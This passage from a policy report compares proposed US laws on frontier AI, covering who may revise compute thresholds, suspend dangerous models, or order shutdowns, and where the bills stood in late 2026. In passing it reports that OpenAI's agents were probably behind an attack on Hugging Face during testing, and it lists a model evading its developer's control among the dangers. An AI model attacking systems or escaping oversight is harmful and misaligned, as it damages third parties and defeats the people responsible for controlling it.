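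Congress could reduce these risks by listing the powers it wants to give officials. A statute could let them raise or lower the compute threshold, decide which compute counts, and add a capability test for named dangers. It could tie these powers to one definition of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act already contains. Courts would have clear instructions to enforce, and officials could still respond to a change in training methods. Officials could not regulate a kind of danger outside the list, but Congress may reasonably want to decide itself whether to add one.

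### Secrecy and industry influence

Officials who can raise or lower a threshold could abuse that power, and secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The hacking threshold under the June 2026 executive order has this weakness because it is classified. The FRONTIER Act is more open, because the Under Secretary would have to invite comments on a proposed change and publish the reasons for each review's conclusion.

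Companies, which know the most about their models, still have influence when the procedures are public. More than a dozen groups, including ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders on 16 September to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

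The Under Secretary's power to raise a threshold but not lower it would strengthen the industry's position. Developers could ask for an increase, but anyone worried about a dangerous model below the threshold could ask only for no change. The courts would not fully correct this imbalance, because a company newly burdened by a rule can usually sue, while members of the public who fear an increase may struggle to show the specific injury that federal courts require.

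It also matters who appoints the official. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, calls the future Under Secretary one of the world's most important figures in the regulation of frontier AI. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could choose this person alone, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. According to the post, this is probably a drafting accident, because an earlier draft gave most of the work to the director of CAISI. Senate confirmation would let senators question a nominee about the threshold.

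A deadline can stop officials from blocking a model's release simply by not finishing their review. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take up to 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed the deadline.

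This protects developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through before finishing its tests. The bill would also have the Commerce Department work with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to write the rules for covered models.

### Who can suspend a model

Revising a threshold takes months even under a fast procedure, so a government that finds an immediate danger needs another power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict or suspend a frontier model over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

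The Office of Rep. Trahan describes two stages of orders. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that would expire after 45 days. The Secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning if the danger were too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding.

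Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. A developer that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

Anthropic wants a judge involved before a suspension begins. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill. The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Commerce Department officials who decided that a model posed such a risk could not shut it down themselves and would have to ask a judge of the same Washington court.

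The two proposals therefore differ mainly in whether a model stays available during a dispute over its danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can be off while the developer challenges the order, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps it available until the judge rules. Anthropic's list of dangers, as Politico reported it, is also shorter. It includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that evades its developer's control, but not the chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons on the FRONTIER Act's list.

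The two bills could have led to different outcomes when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June 2026. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the jailbreak should not have met either bill's standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary might still have reached a different preliminary view and issued a provisional order. The actual controls lasted 18 days, within the 45-day limit, but the Secretary would have had to tell Anthropic what the concern was and how to get the order lifted. Under Anthropic's draft, customers would have kept both models unless the government had persuaded a judge.

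Neither proposal would necessarily stop officials from using another law. The FRONTIER Act makes its orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still use export controls again by citing another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology. It could also use them on models below the compute threshold. Anthropic's draft seems stricter, since it would bar any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Its effect on export licences would depend on the wording, because a licence requirement is not formally a suspension.

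Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspensions harder, because it has just been through one. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic wrote a bill that would regulate it, and that the bill's harm figures are high. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

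Requiring a judge's approval is defensible. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and a neutral person would check the government's evidence before millions of users lost a service. However, the judge would have to understand technical and perhaps classified evidence very quickly. If a model were already attacking hospitals, the delay from even a short hearing could lead to deaths.

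A compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but end the suspension after a few days unless a judge approved it. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days are longer than an emergency alone requires, because officials who can justify an order should be able to show a judge some evidence within a week.

Either power would also depend on someone noticing the danger. A week passed after the attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible, so no official could have ordered it to stop them in time. Both proposals would require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. This requirement would help only if the evaluators could see what a developer does inside its systems.

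### A duty of care and a kill switch

Senators have considered an approach that depends less on revising numerical thresholds. According to The News, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted a Senate bill on catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would create a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

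A duty to take "reasonable steps" can become stricter without a new rule. If most leading developers start isolating their hacking tests properly, a developer that does not will find it harder to defend its conduct as reasonable. But a developer may learn what the duty required only after an official or court decides that it did too little, and officials applying a vague standard could treat two similar companies differently. The law would still need to specify which developers owe the duty.

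Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

That revenue test could exempt each new generation when people know least about it. If "it" means the particular model, a model released in September has no revenue from the previous year, no matter how many people use it. The gap would be smaller if the law counted a product such as ChatGPT, with all its updates, as one system. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems the developer does not offer to others. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu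 introduced the bill, began during a test of an unreleased model.

### Where the bills stand

No federal law gave officials any of these powers in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce their bill the following week. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that months of hearings had produced no consensus bill by late November, and cites disputes over which committees should lead.

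Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats can't enact a law alone if President Trump vetoes it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry, and that the accord he signed with technology executives in September relies mainly on voluntary measures.
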